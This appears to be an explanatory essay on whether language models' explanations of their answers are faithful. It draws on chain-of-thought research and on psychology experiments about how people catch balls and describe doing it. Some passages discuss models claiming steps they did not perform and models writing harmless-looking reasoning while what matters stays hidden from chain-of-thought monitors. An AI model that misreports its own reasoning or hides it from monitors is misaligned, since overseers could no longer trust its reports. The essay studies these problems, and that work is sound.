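# When a language model's explanation does not match how it does the task

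## What a language model's explanation is, and what it would mean to trust it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People use products that run on such models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to answer questions, write software, sort documents and advise on decisions. Users who ask one of these products how it reached an answer nearly always get an account, usually a fluent and sensible one. A self-explanation is any text a model produces that describes how or why it reached an answer. Researchers have documented many cases in which the answer is right but the self-explanation is wrong. Anyone who wants to rely on a self-explanation therefore needs to know where it comes from and what could make it true.

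### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer takes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the text and computes a new list, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

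Within a single pass through a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result that first appears in layer 60 can get back to layer 5 only if the model writes something down, because each written token enters at the first layer, where every later pass can use it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, builds its argument on this fact. A model with 80 layers can perform at most about 80 steps in sequence in one pass, however many it performs in parallel. Once it has written 100 tokens, the longest possible sequence is about 100 times as long.

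That is why writing out its reasoning helps a model. Suppose a user asks for 47 times 86, and the model first writes that 47 times 80 is 3,760, then that 47 times 6 is 282, and then gives 4,042. The pass that produces the answer can use both intermediate results because they are already in the text. A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before its answer and can use when answering. Now suppose the model gives 4,042 at once, the user asks how it got there, and the model writes the same two lines. Here they are an after-the-fact explanation, and they can't have contributed to the answer because the model had already given it.

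An explanation written after the answer cannot have caused the answer, but it can still be true. The forward passes that produce the explanation have access to activations from earlier in the conversation, so some information about how the answer arose may be available to report. Experiments have to test whether models use any of it.

A chain of thought may or may not help cause the answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) calls these cases chain of thought as computation and chain of thought as rationalisation. Korbak and colleagues similarly separate tasks that a model cannot do without writing out its reasoning from tasks where it tends to do so but doesn't need to. On an easy question, the activations may already settle the answer in the first pass, in which case the reasoning that follows doesn't change it. Even on hard tasks, the text can be incomplete. Korbak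 and colleagues acknowledge that a model might write harmless-looking reasoning that it needs for the task, while something else that matters to the outcome stays in the activations.

Philosophers described the human version of this gap long before language models existed. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how from knowing that. A person can tell jokes well without being able to state a single rule of joke-telling, and someone who can recite the rules may still tell jokes badly. Ryle argued that knowing how does not reduce to knowing that, because if every intelligent act required consulting a rule, consulting that rule intelligently would require another rule, and so on without end. Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of recognising a face. Tacit competence is the ability to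 do a task well, whether or not one can say how. People who catch balls well but describe the catch wrongly have it. Language models plausibly have a great deal of it, since nobody programs their methods into them. As Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* explains, they learn their own strategies during training, and a model that learns a strategy does not necessarily learn to describe it.

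### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what produced the model's answer. Most later work relies on this distinction.

An invented case shows how much a model's explanation can differ from how it does the task. A housing association uses a model to sort tenants' repair requests into urgent and routine. Suppose the model decides almost entirely by whether the message opens with a greeting, because in the examples it learned from, people with an emergency tended to skip the greeting. A tenant writes, with no greeting, that water is coming through the kitchen ceiling, and the model marks the request urgent.

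The model might write that the request is urgent because water near electrical wiring is dangerous. Any housing officer would accept that explanation, but it does not describe how the model made the decision. The model might instead write that the request is urgent because the message has no greeting. The officer would probably suspect a software fault, yet this explanation is faithful. Of the two, only this explanation would let the officer foresee that the model will treat a politely worded report of a gas leak as routine.

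The officer cannot tell the two apart by reading them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality to measure faithfulness, because those judgements measure plausibility. Someone who could see that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also rule out measuring faithfulness by whether people make better decisions when given the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system worked.

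In their example of what can go wrong, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, worse than one that nobody believes. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) raises the same concern about today's language models and argues that demand for friendly interfaces rewards plausibility, possibly at the expense of faithfulness.

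Faithfulness is a matter of degree. A few sentences cannot reproduce billions of arithmetic operations, so every explanation leaves something out, and someone who looks hard enough can always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to keep failing strict yes-or-no tests, which they thought was unproductive. They asked for a graded standard that would let researchers call an explanation faithful enough to be useful for a particular task or kind of input.

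### Three forms of divergence

A divergence is a mismatch between a model's explanation of its behaviour and the computation that produced that behaviour. Divergences take three forms, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

The explanation may leave out an influence, as the talk of wiring left out the greeting. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, defines faithfulness in terms of this kind of mismatch, as the gap between the concepts that an explanation implies were influential and those that truly were. An investigator can find such a gap without examining the model's internals, by changing one feature of the input and seeing whether the answer changes. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a line of prose must leave out parts of a computation spread across a whole network, so an omission may show only that the explanation is incomplete.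 They have a point, but some omissions matter more than others. The housing officer loses nothing if the explanation fails to mention that the message was in English, but would stop using the model if they knew that the greeting had influenced its answer.

The explanation may also describe the wrong method. For example, a model may add two numbers one way but output an explanation that describes carrying the one, as taught in school. Varying the input may reveal little because both methods give the same sums, so the investigator needs independent knowledge of how the model does the task.

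A model's explanation may also include a step that never took place. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* mentions invented steps that look coherent to a human reader, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a model that claimed steps it had not performed. If the step would have left a record outside the model, as running a program or opening a file would, a reader can tell from the log whether it happened. Double-checking a total leaves no such record, so testing a claim to have done it may require examining the model's activations.

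The forms overlap. For example, a model that wrongly describes carrying the one has also reported a carry that did not happen, if its explanation is read literally. Distinguishing the forms is still useful because a test that catches one can miss the others.

### What a reader may want from an explanation

Trusting an explanation means using it for something, and readers use explanations for different things. An engineer repairing a model wants to know the mechanism, meaning the internal steps that led from input to output. A tenant whose request went to the routine pile wants to know what influenced that one answer. The housing officer deciding whether to leave the model unattended over a holiday weekend wants to predict its other answers. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a test of this last use, called forward simulation, in which people see an input and an explanation and try to work out what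 the model decided, without access to the model. An explanation's simulatability is how well someone who has read it can predict the model's answers to other inputs.

A reader can reasonably trust an explanation for one of these uses but not for another. The schoolbook account of addition is wrong about the mechanism, but a reader who believed it would predict the model's sums almost perfectly, as long as the model adds correctly. The remark about the greeting is right about the influence and supports good predictions, but it reveals almost nothing about how the network detects a greeting. An explanation can also be right about what influenced one answer but a poor guide to the next, if the model weighs things differently there.

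Some of the sharper disagreements in the field look milder in this light. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. In Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), the computer scientist Alona Fyshe goes further and advises against using chains of thought to ensure safety or even to debug. Korbak and colleagues agree that the text is incomplete but still recommend reading it, because when a model misbehaves, its chain of thought often contains the plan. A reader looking for warning signs does not need to know the full mechanism. But the absence of warning signs is not strong evidence that nothing is wrong, as Korbak and colleagues also accept.

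Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested whether evidence that a model's written reasoning is faithful is also evidence that it can be monitored. They had an open model, DeepSeek-14B, look for security flaws in computer code, then removed a pattern in its activations that accompanied the written step of identifying a flaw. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns, which is some evidence that the written step was related to the answer. They then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade the analyses, given the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer. The jury matched the human grade 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by always guessing the most common grade.

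A second experiment had the opposite result. The researchers planted cues that appealed to an authority, and an automated monitor correctly distinguished the cases in which the model changed its answer from those in which it did not. But seven analyses of the activations failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. Neither result is strong. The difference from random patterns was at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.051), and a rule that looked only at the final answer did as well as the monitor. Still, the experiments illustrate why a claim about one property needs its own evidence.

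### The reasoning that users see

In many current products, the reader never sees the chain of thought. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* describes the visible text as a summary written by a different model from the one that did the reasoning. No setting returns the original reasoning, and the newest Claude models hide the summary too unless a developer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and offers a summary on request, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement under the name "thought summaries". According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models that followed return a summary.

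A summary may not match the chain of thought, which itself may not match the computation. Li and colleagues point out that summarising can remove hedges, abandoned attempts and self-corrections, which a reader would need to judge how certain the reasoning was, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not test how often this happens. Their experiments used raw reasoning from open models, and a good result on raw reasoning may not hold for the summary a user sees.

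Asking the model afterwards does not reliably get around the problem, because the model may no longer have access to its reasoning. By default, OpenAI models released before GPT-5.6 cannot access their reasoning from earlier turns when a user asks a follow-up question, while GPT-5.6 models can if it is available. Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning in context for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, and removes it for older ones. When a user asks an older model "how did you get that?", the model has the question and its answer but not the reasoning it wrote in between.

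## What people can do with moving objects and what they say about it

Long before language models existed, psychologists asked people how they do things and checked their answers. Moving objects suit this research because researchers can calculate where a ball should go and film how a person responds to it.

### Mistaken beliefs about motion

McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980), in *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, showed 47 students diagrams of balls moving along curved paths and asked them to draw each ball's path once nothing forced it to curve. The correct path is always a straight line. When a ball leaves a curved tube lying flat on a table, the wall of the tube no longer pushes it sideways, so it stops turning. The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* reported at the time that 33% of the students drew the ball still curving after it left a C-shaped tube,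 and 51% after it left a spiral tube. For a ball whirled on a string and then let go, 30% made the same mistake.

Most of these students had studied physics, 22 in a high school course and 10 in at least one college course. Some explained their answers by telling the interviewers that the tube or string gives the ball a curving momentum, which then wears off. Medieval scholars held a similar theory, in which a moving body carries an "impetus" that gradually runs out.

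People are also wrong about throwing, which nearly everyone has done. *Understanding Projectile Acceleration* (Hecht and Bertamini, 2000) reports paper-and-pencil tests in which up to half the participants believed that a ball keeps speeding up after it leaves the thrower's hand, although nothing is pushing it forward by then. According to the review *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* (2023), participants placed the ball's top speed about a third of the way along its path, and the bias persisted when they watched animations of the throw.

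The wording of the question affects people's answers. Jennings and Davies (2017), in *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*, describe an experiment in which people were shown the spiral on paper and told it was a garden hose. They correctly predicted that the water would come out straight, but still wrongly predicted the ball's path. Presumably they remembered how water leaves a hose but had no memory of a ball leaving a spiral tube.

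Nobody practises drawing the path of an imaginary ball, though. These results show that people hold false beliefs about motion, but they don't show that anyone does a task one way and describes it another way. To show that, a researcher has to know how people do the task, and catching a ball is one of the few everyday skills for which researchers have a good explanation.

### How a catcher knows where to run

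A person who sees a ball coming straight towards them has to decide whether to stay put, run forwards or run back. They can decide using only the angle of their gaze above the horizontal as they watch the ball. This is much easier than estimating the ball's speed and direction and calculating where it will land, which would also work in principle.

Ignore air resistance for now, and suppose that the ball leaves the thrower's hand at the height of the catcher's eyes. Let v be its horizontal speed, g the acceleration due to gravity, t the time since release and T the length of the whole flight. If the ball is going to reach the catcher's eye, then at time t it still has a horizontal distance of v(T − t) to cover. Its height above eye level is ½ g t (T − t), which is zero at release and zero again at the catch. The tangent of the gaze angle is the height divided by the horizontal distance. The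 factor (T − t) appears in both, so it cancels, leaving

tan(angle) = g t / (2 v)

So the tangent grows at a constant rate from release to catch. The angle also grows, but more and more slowly, because the steeper the angle is, the less it increases for the same increase in the tangent.

A ball thrown 20 metres at 45 degrees moves horizontally at about 9.9 metres per second and is in the air for about two seconds. It reaches its highest point, about 5 metres, after one second. The catcher's gaze is at about 14 degrees after half a second, 26 degrees after one second, 37 degrees after one and a half and 45 degrees after two. The gaze rises by nearly 20 degrees in the second half of the flight, even though the ball falls 5 metres, because the ball is getting closer.

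The same throw looks different to someone standing in the wrong place:

| Time since release | Catcher 3 m too far back | Catcher in the right place | Catcher 3 m too far forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 12° | 14° | 17° |
| 1 s | 21° | 26° | 35° |
| 1.5 s | 25° | 37° | 61° |
| 2 s | 3° | 45° | ball has passed overhead |

The catcher's gaze rises and then sinks if the ball is going to land short, and rises faster and faster if it is going over the catcher's head. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, point out that these patterns hold whatever the speed of the throw, with or without air resistance. Once the ball has dipped below the catcher's current line of sight, it can't come back up to it, because gravity speeds up its fall while the air slows its approach.

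Studies of people running to catch balls have found that they adjust their speed so that the angle of their gaze keeps rising at a decreasing rate. A catcher who is running forwards speeds up if the gaze starts to sink, and slows down if its rise starts to accelerate. Psychologists call this optic acceleration cancellation. It corrects errors as they arise, like a thermostat, and gets the catcher to the landing point at the same moment as the ball without predicting where that point is.

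The rule can be stated in one sentence, and it relies on something people can sense, since they know whether they are looking up or down. A critic can object to the usual example of tacit competence, riding a bicycle, on the grounds that no one could put the relevant sensations into words, but that objection is hard to make here.

### What catchers say they do

Reed and colleagues questioned three groups of people, and gave each group more help than the last.

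The first group was 18 people aged 19 to 27 who all considered themselves better than average at ball games. They imagined a ball coming from 20 metres away and explained how they would know whether to stay, run forwards or run back. Only one, a physics graduate student trying to work out the answer from first principles, mentioned the angle of gaze. He was wrong about how the angle is used and said he had never thought of it before. Some of the others credited "experience", which is true but doesn't explain what they had learned. The rest said they watched for the highest point of the flight, and stayed where they were if it was halfway between the thrower and themselves, ran forwards if it was nearer the thrower, and ran back if it was nearer to them.

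People don't catch balls that way, since they set off in the right direction before the ball reaches its highest point. Air resistance also makes the path lopsided, so the highest point is not halfway along it. Nor can the catcher see when the ball peaks. In the worked example, the catcher's gaze is at about 26 degrees at that moment and is still rising smoothly. Reed and colleagues suspect that people were imagining the throw from the side, where the peak is obvious, rather than from the catcher's position.

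Perhaps it hadn't occurred to them to mention the angle. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore explained the angle to 24 students, using a rising rocket and a descending parachutist as examples, and asked how it would change during a gentle throw from 8 metres. The students considered five versions of the throw, in which the ball landed short, reached them at knee height, reached eye level, came in high above the head, or flew over them. They also rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

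Average accuracy was as high as 98% for some throws, but only 28% for the ball caught at eye level. Most students thought their gaze would go up and then down, and a third described a symmetrical rise and fall. They were about equally confident for all five throws. The seven who played for their university or region were no more accurate than the rest. Agreement among the three judges who marked the descriptions was low (0.21, where 1 is perfect), so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution, but differences in marking are unlikely to explain such a large gap in accuracy.

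The students described their gaze correctly in four cases out of five, but Reed and colleagues think they may not have known how it behaves in any of them. The students may have had no access to what their gaze does and relied instead on a simple theory that the ball goes up and comes down and the eyes follow it. This theory gives the right answer for a ball that lands short. For a ball that flies overhead, anyone can work out that they will end up looking straight up. The theory fails only when the ball arrives at eye level, because the gaze then keeps rising while the ball falls, and this is the case the students got wrong. They were equally confident in all their answers, as one would expect if the answers all came from the same source. The correct answers are therefore weak evidence that the students could observe their own method.

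In the third experiment, nine students chose from seven descriptions of how the gaze might move, one of which was "up at a decreasing rate". When they imagined an eye-level catch, they scored 0.44 out of 1. The researchers then threw 20 balls to each student from 8 metres, told them to concentrate on their angle of gaze, and filmed the catches. The students chose again after every throw. For balls they had just caught in front of the face, they averaged 0.53. With nine people, an improvement of that size could easily be chance.

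On the throw that each person caught closest to eye level, the film confirmed that the gaze had risen throughout. One of the nine people said so, six said that it had risen and then stayed constant, and two said that it had risen and then dropped sharply at the last moment. The six were not far off, because the rise does slow towards the end, and they may have been honestly describing how it felt. Reed and colleagues reply that the change must be detectable, because catchers in earlier work had controlled the rise at angles above 50 degrees, well above the 35 or so reached here. But this shows only that whatever guides the legs can detect the change. The two who reported a drop are better evidence that people's accounts can differ from what they did, since nothing in what they had just seen went down.

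The more skilled players in this group were more confident than the non-players, averaging 7.7 out of 10 against 5.35, but no more accurate. The comparison involved only two skilled players and four non-players, so it is weak evidence despite its p-value. It agrees with the second experiment, where neither skill nor confidence predicted who was right.

### Two criteria for hidden knowledge

Some psychologists deny that unconscious knowledge exists, and they have had good reasons to doubt the evidence for it. In one experiment, people stood on a balancing platform and tracked a moving target. They got better at a 25-second stretch that kept recurring, apparently without noticing the repetition. Other researchers then found simpler regularities in the target's movement that could explain the improvement. If people had learned those instead, their failure to mention the recurring stretch was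 not evidence of unconscious knowledge.

David Shanks and Mark St. John reviewed this literature in 1994 and proposed two criteria for any claim that people use information they cannot report. The information criterion requires that the information people fail to report is the information that controls their behaviour. The sensitivity criterion requires that the researchers have done all they reasonably could to get people to report it.

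Reed and colleagues designed their third experiment to make it easier for people to show what they knew. Choosing from a list is easier than describing something unprompted, and answering straight after a catch is easier than imagining one. The extra help seems to have had some effect. The score after a real catch was 0.53, nearly double the 0.28 from free description, although the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). But the extra help cannot explain away people's confidence. Someone who half-knows the answer might keep quiet or hedge, but these people were as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones.

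The information criterion is harder to satisfy, because it requires knowing how people catch. The researchers argue that optic acceleration cancellation is the only theory anyone has offered for balls coming straight at the catcher, and that it accounts for 99% of the variation in the data from running catchers. (A rival theory covers balls that make the catcher run sideways.) They add that even if people control some other quantity, it must rise and fall with the angle of gaze, so anyone who was aware of it could work out the right answer when asked about the angle.

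The fallback seems to overestimate how well people make inferences. Students who had passed physics courses knew that free objects travel in straight lines, yet a good number of them still drew the ball curving out of the tube. The film from the third experiment doesn't settle the matter either. It records what the catchers saw, but they could move only a metre, so the geometry of the throw made their gaze almost certain to rise, whatever they used to guide themselves. The claim about control is probably right, but it is an inference from earlier studies, which are good but observed other people running.

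Shanks and St. John also objected to a similar argument about grammar. People who speak correctly without being able to state the rules might hold those rules only as the strengths of connections between nerve cells. Nobody could report these, so in their view they should not count as hidden knowledge. Reed and colleagues agree that the rule for catching is probably stored that way. In 2003 McLeod, one of the three, had described a small artificial neural network that received the changing gaze angle as input and produced a running speed. After about 50 rounds of selecting and recombining the best versions, the network used the same strategy as human catchers, though nothing in it resembled a sentence about gaze. But even if people cannot report the rule, they could still report the gaze angle it depends on, and Reed and colleagues asked them about that angle in the second and third experiments.

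The separation between how people catch a ball and how they say they do it may be useful, because a catcher who followed the popular theory and ran so that their gaze went up and then down would miss the ball.

### Catching, releasing and drawing

Reed and colleagues compared what people said with what other studies had shown people do. Smith, Battaglia and Vul (2018), in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, tested both in the same people, using the same physical problem. A ball swings on a cord, and someone cuts the cord. If the cut comes at the bottom of the swing, the ball is moving sideways and falls in a curve, but at the very end of the swing it is momentarily still and drops straight down.

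Thirty-two students did three tasks, after the researchers excluded three others for responding at random. In the catching task, they watched the pendulum on a screen, where a knife symbol marked where the cord would be cut, and moved a bucket to where the ball would land. In the releasing task, the bucket stayed put and they chose when to cut the cord. Each of these two tasks had 48 different trials, repeated five times. The students saw whether the ball had landed in the bucket but not its flight, and the researchers found no sign that they improved with practice. Afterwards, on paper diagrams of the pendulum at four points in its swing, the students drew the path the ball would take from each.

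The researchers then built a model of a person who knows Newton's laws but is uncertain about what they see and imprecise in their timing. Its predictions correlated with the students' average responses at 0.988 for catching and 0.998 for releasing. It also reproduced their mistakes, such as a tendency to put the bucket too near the middle of the screen when catching. Four alternative models with incorrect physics fitted the responses less well. In one, the ball always drops straight down, and in another it follows the arc for a while before falling.

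In separate analyses of each student, the Newtonian model was the best fit for 24 of the 32 (75%) in the catching and releasing tasks. Only seven (22%) drew paths that were at least roughly right, and two got all four diagrams right. The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because one comes from fitting models to hundreds of responses and the other from raters sorting four sketches into categories. But other comparisons support the contrast between what students did and what they drew. Students' bucket placements on some trials correlated with their placements on others (0.52 on average) but only weakly with their drawings (0.17). None of the eight students whose catching and releasing best fitted a wrong model drew the kind of path that their model implied.

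The drawings might have been worse only because the diagrams didn't move. In a second experiment with 67 people, half watched the pendulum swing before drawing the path on the screen and half saw only a still picture. Seeing the motion changed some answers but didn't make them more accurate. When the cord was cut at the end of the swing, 24% of those who saw the still picture correctly drew the ball dropping straight down. Only 6% of those who had watched it swing did so, apparently because the rest of them thought the ball would keep some of its speed.

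Smith and colleagues conclude that people have at least two systems for reasoning about motion. One simulates what will happen and is fairly accurate, while the other combines rules that people can say aloud, such as "it's going right and gravity pulls it down". They admit that people could instead have one system whose output is noisier when they draw. Their main argument against this is that people make the same errors when they describe motion in words, even if they haven't drawn anything first. The instructions may also have mattered. People had to place the bucket accurately to catch the ball, but they may have thought a drawing only needed to show the general idea of the path.

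The accurate tasks are only loosely "action". Participants moved a mouse and watched a screen, and Smith and colleagues note that some researchers would class this as perception and say that a separate system guides the hand. So the experiment shows that people can use more accurate physics than their drawings suggest, which is slightly different from showing what physics guides their movements.

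### Real balls, and beliefs that reach the hand

In 1993 Krist, Fieberg and Wilkening had children push a tennis ball off the edge of a raised surface so that it would land on a target on the floor. The higher the surface, the longer the ball is in the air and the less speed it needs. The required speed is proportional to the horizontal distance divided by the square root of the height. To hit a target one metre from the edge, the ball needs about 5 metres per second from a height of 20 centimetres, and half that from 80 centimetres. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* recounts that the children's pushes followed this rule, but that they ignored height when they had to judge the right speed without pushing the ball.

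Jennings and Davies built a 90-centimetre-tall version of the spiral tube in the 1980 diagrams and sent a metal ball through it. Of the students who drew the path on paper, 62.5% got it wrong. Another group, who picked from six printed paths with the real tube in front of them, did even worse. A third group, who had to catch the ball as it came out, were right far more often than either. The comparison is rough, because the researchers counted a catch as correct if the knuckle of the index finger was within an inch of the true path, but counted a drawing as wrong if the line curved at all. The catchers also had to wait until the ball had passed a mark before reaching for it, so they may have partly seen where it was going.

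In other experiments, some people act on their mistaken beliefs about motion. Many people think that an object dropped by someone who is walking falls straight down, but it keeps moving forward with the walker. In a 1983 experiment by McCloskey and colleagues, people walked along holding a ball and tried to drop it on a target on the floor. About half let go directly above the target and missed. Krist (2000), in *Development of naive beliefs about moving objects*, ran a similar test with children and adults and again found that their actions were in line with their beliefs. McCloskey and another colleague had people push a puck through a curved channel. Only a straight shot could get through, but a quarter of the people tried to make the puck curve.

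Physics lessons can also be the source of the false belief. In *The Galileo bias*, Oberle, McBeath and colleagues (2005) studied the belief that all objects fall at the same rate, which is true in a vacuum but not in air. The belief was most common among people who had been taught physics, and it affected how they performed when dropping balls. In contrast, although many people believe that heavy things fall much faster than light ones, a 1989 experiment found that a falling ball's weight did not affect how well they timed a catch.

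Practice may explain part of this pattern. People have caught and thrown things all their lives, but hardly anyone has dropped a ball on a target while walking past it, and someone with no practised method may have only a theory to rely on. Practice can't explain all of it, because the students in Smith and colleagues' study were good at using an on-screen bucket to catch a ball released from a pendulum, which is also an unfamiliar task. People act on their false beliefs about motion in some tasks but not in others, and their explanations would have helped predict a miss only when they act on those beliefs.

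### Where people's reasons come from

If people are not observing their own method when they describe it, the description must come from somewhere else. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gave the best-known answer in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), using evidence that did not involve balls.

In one study, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect when the researchers asked about it directly. In another study, students memorised lists of word pairs, and some students' lists included "ocean–moon". When later asked to name a detergent, those students were about twice as likely as the others to say Tide. They explained that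 Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked for a reason, people look for a plausible one, using the same ideas about cause and effect that they would apply to a stranger. If the plausible reason is also the real one, their report is correct, but a stranger could have guessed the same thing. Nisbett and Wilson supported this with cases in which outsiders, given only a description of the situation, named much the same influences as the people who had been in it. Reed and colleagues' catchers fit this argument, because their theory about balls and eyes happened to be right for some throws but was wrong for the most important one.

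Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged some limits to their claim. They accepted that people know things about themselves that observers don't, such as what they are paying attention to, what they feel and what they intend to do. But they doubted whether people can see how one of these leads to another. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied that the accuracy of people's reports depends greatly on what they are asked and when. They argued that people who think aloud during a task can report what is on their mind fairly accurately, and that many of the famous failures came from asking afterwards about things people had never attended to. That is a fair criticism of the stockings study. It is harder to apply to the nine students who concentrated on their gaze, caught a ball and were asked about it at once, since eight of them still chose the wrong description.

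## What carries over from people to language models

Experiments on ball catchers are evidence about people. To apply them to language models takes an argument from analogy, with three premises:

1. People can be good at a task while holding the method in a form that they cannot put into words.
2. When someone asks how they do it, they offer a theory that sounds right, and they are no less confident when it is wrong.
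3. Language models resemble people in both respects, and no difference between the two undermines the comparison.

If all of this holds, a model that performs a task well may give a confident, plausible and false account of how it does so. The research on catching supports the claims about people, at least for some tasks, but the claim about models needs separate evidence.

### Skills held in weights

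Reed and colleagues argue that catchers cannot state their rule because it is stored in the strengths of connections between nerve cells. A verbal report needs concepts, which people can combine freely with other concepts, and connection strengths cannot be combined this way. A language model's skills closely resemble the catchers' in this respect, because they also take the form of connection strengths, called weights. Training sets these numbers, which determine how each layer turns one list of activations into the next.

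Storing a method in its weights doesn't by itself prevent a model from describing it. The fact that Paris is the capital of France is in the weights too, and the model can easily state it. Whether a model can also describe its own methods depends on whether training has given it a way to put them into words, which apparently happens sometimes. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites experiments in which models learned a rule implicitly and could sometimes state it afterwards. It also cites findings that apparent self-knowledge may not require real access to a model's internals.

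Cheng (2026) takes the premise much further in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*. Cheng argues that if people could write down everything a model does as readable rules, the result would be an expert system, the kind of hand-written, rule-based program that dominated AI in the 1980s. Because expert systems were far weaker than language models, Cheng concludes that no such set of rules can exist. But that history shows only that the rules people managed to write were inadequate. Cheng also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that models cannot explain themselves. The theorem limits what a formal system can prove, but a system that cannot prove everything about itself might still describe one of its procedures correctly. An ability that is hard for its possessor to describe can also be easy for someone else to describe. The rule for catching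 fits in a single sentence, although the people who catch by it don't seem able to state it.

### Whether there is a rule to report

A model's explanation that it followed a certain rule can be true only if something inside the model corresponds to that rule. In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed conditions under which a network has tacit knowledge of a rule. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies these conditions to language models.

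Budding's example is a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". It might have memorised each sentence separately, or it might have one internal component that it uses for every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, whatever the wording. In both cases the network behaves as if it followed the rule that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but it doesn't contain that rule as a written statement, the way an expert system would. For Davies, the network has tacit knowledge of the rule only if it has the shared component, because the rule then describes a structure that guides its behaviour.

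Davies sets three conditions. First, the system's inputs and outputs must mean something, which is easy to grant for a system that reads and writes words. Second, its processing must be causally systematic, so that when several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, there is "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" between them. Third, those inputs must share some property inside the system, such as a pattern of activation, that causes the same mechanism to process them all. Davies calls this third condition syntactic structure, though the term does not refer to grammar here.

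Davies doubted that standard neural networks could meet the condition of syntactic structure. A network represents the word "coffee" by slightly different activations in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the two inputs share no identical pattern, nothing guarantees that the same mechanism will handle both. Budding replies that the inputs don't need to share an identical pattern. Language models represent words of similar meaning by similar lists of numbers, and that similarity may be enough for the same mechanism to handle them.

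Budding's evidence that this happens is a 2022 study by Meng and colleagues of GPT-J, an early language model. They located a part of the network that seemed to supply a fact and changed its weights so that, for example, the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such edits generally carried over to prompts with different wording and left most unrelated facts alone. If GPT-J had memorised its sentences one by one, each edit would have changed only one sentence. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to other wordings or affected unrelated facts, and Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, which makes it less certain that Meng and colleagues had found where GPT-J stores a fact.

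More recent work suggests that Davies's conditions may hold for some of a model's abilities and fail for others. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for plain sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, it adds 8 and 6, gets 14, and converts that to February in later layers. This is a very clear example of a causal common factor. The paper also describes a study of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in which researchers searched twenty times for a set of connections that could do a task without the rest of the network. They kept finding different sets with little overlap, and no single connection was indispensable.

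The model has tacit competence whether or not Budding is right about a given ability. If Budding is right, the model uses a particular rule, and its self-explanation can describe that rule correctly or incorrectly. An investigator who finds the shared component can also expect the model to use it for other inputs of the same type. If Budding is wrong and the model reaches each answer through a separate process, an explanation that names a single rule misdescribes the mechanism even if it predicts every answer. The explanation could still be right about what influenced a particular answer, but investigators would have to check such claims case by case.

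Even if Budding is right, models might still be able to describe their methods. Davies's conditions concern how a system works and don't determine what it can report. GPT-J had tacit knowledge, in this sense, of where the Eiffel Tower is and could also report the location, though it presumably could not have reported which layer supplied the answer.

Others use "tacit knowledge" when discussing what language models can learn. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Budding with Collins and Thorne, who argue that language models cannot currently access the unwritten judgement that scientists form by talking within small expert groups. Resolving that dispute would not settle whether models can describe what they do.

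### The account that sounds right

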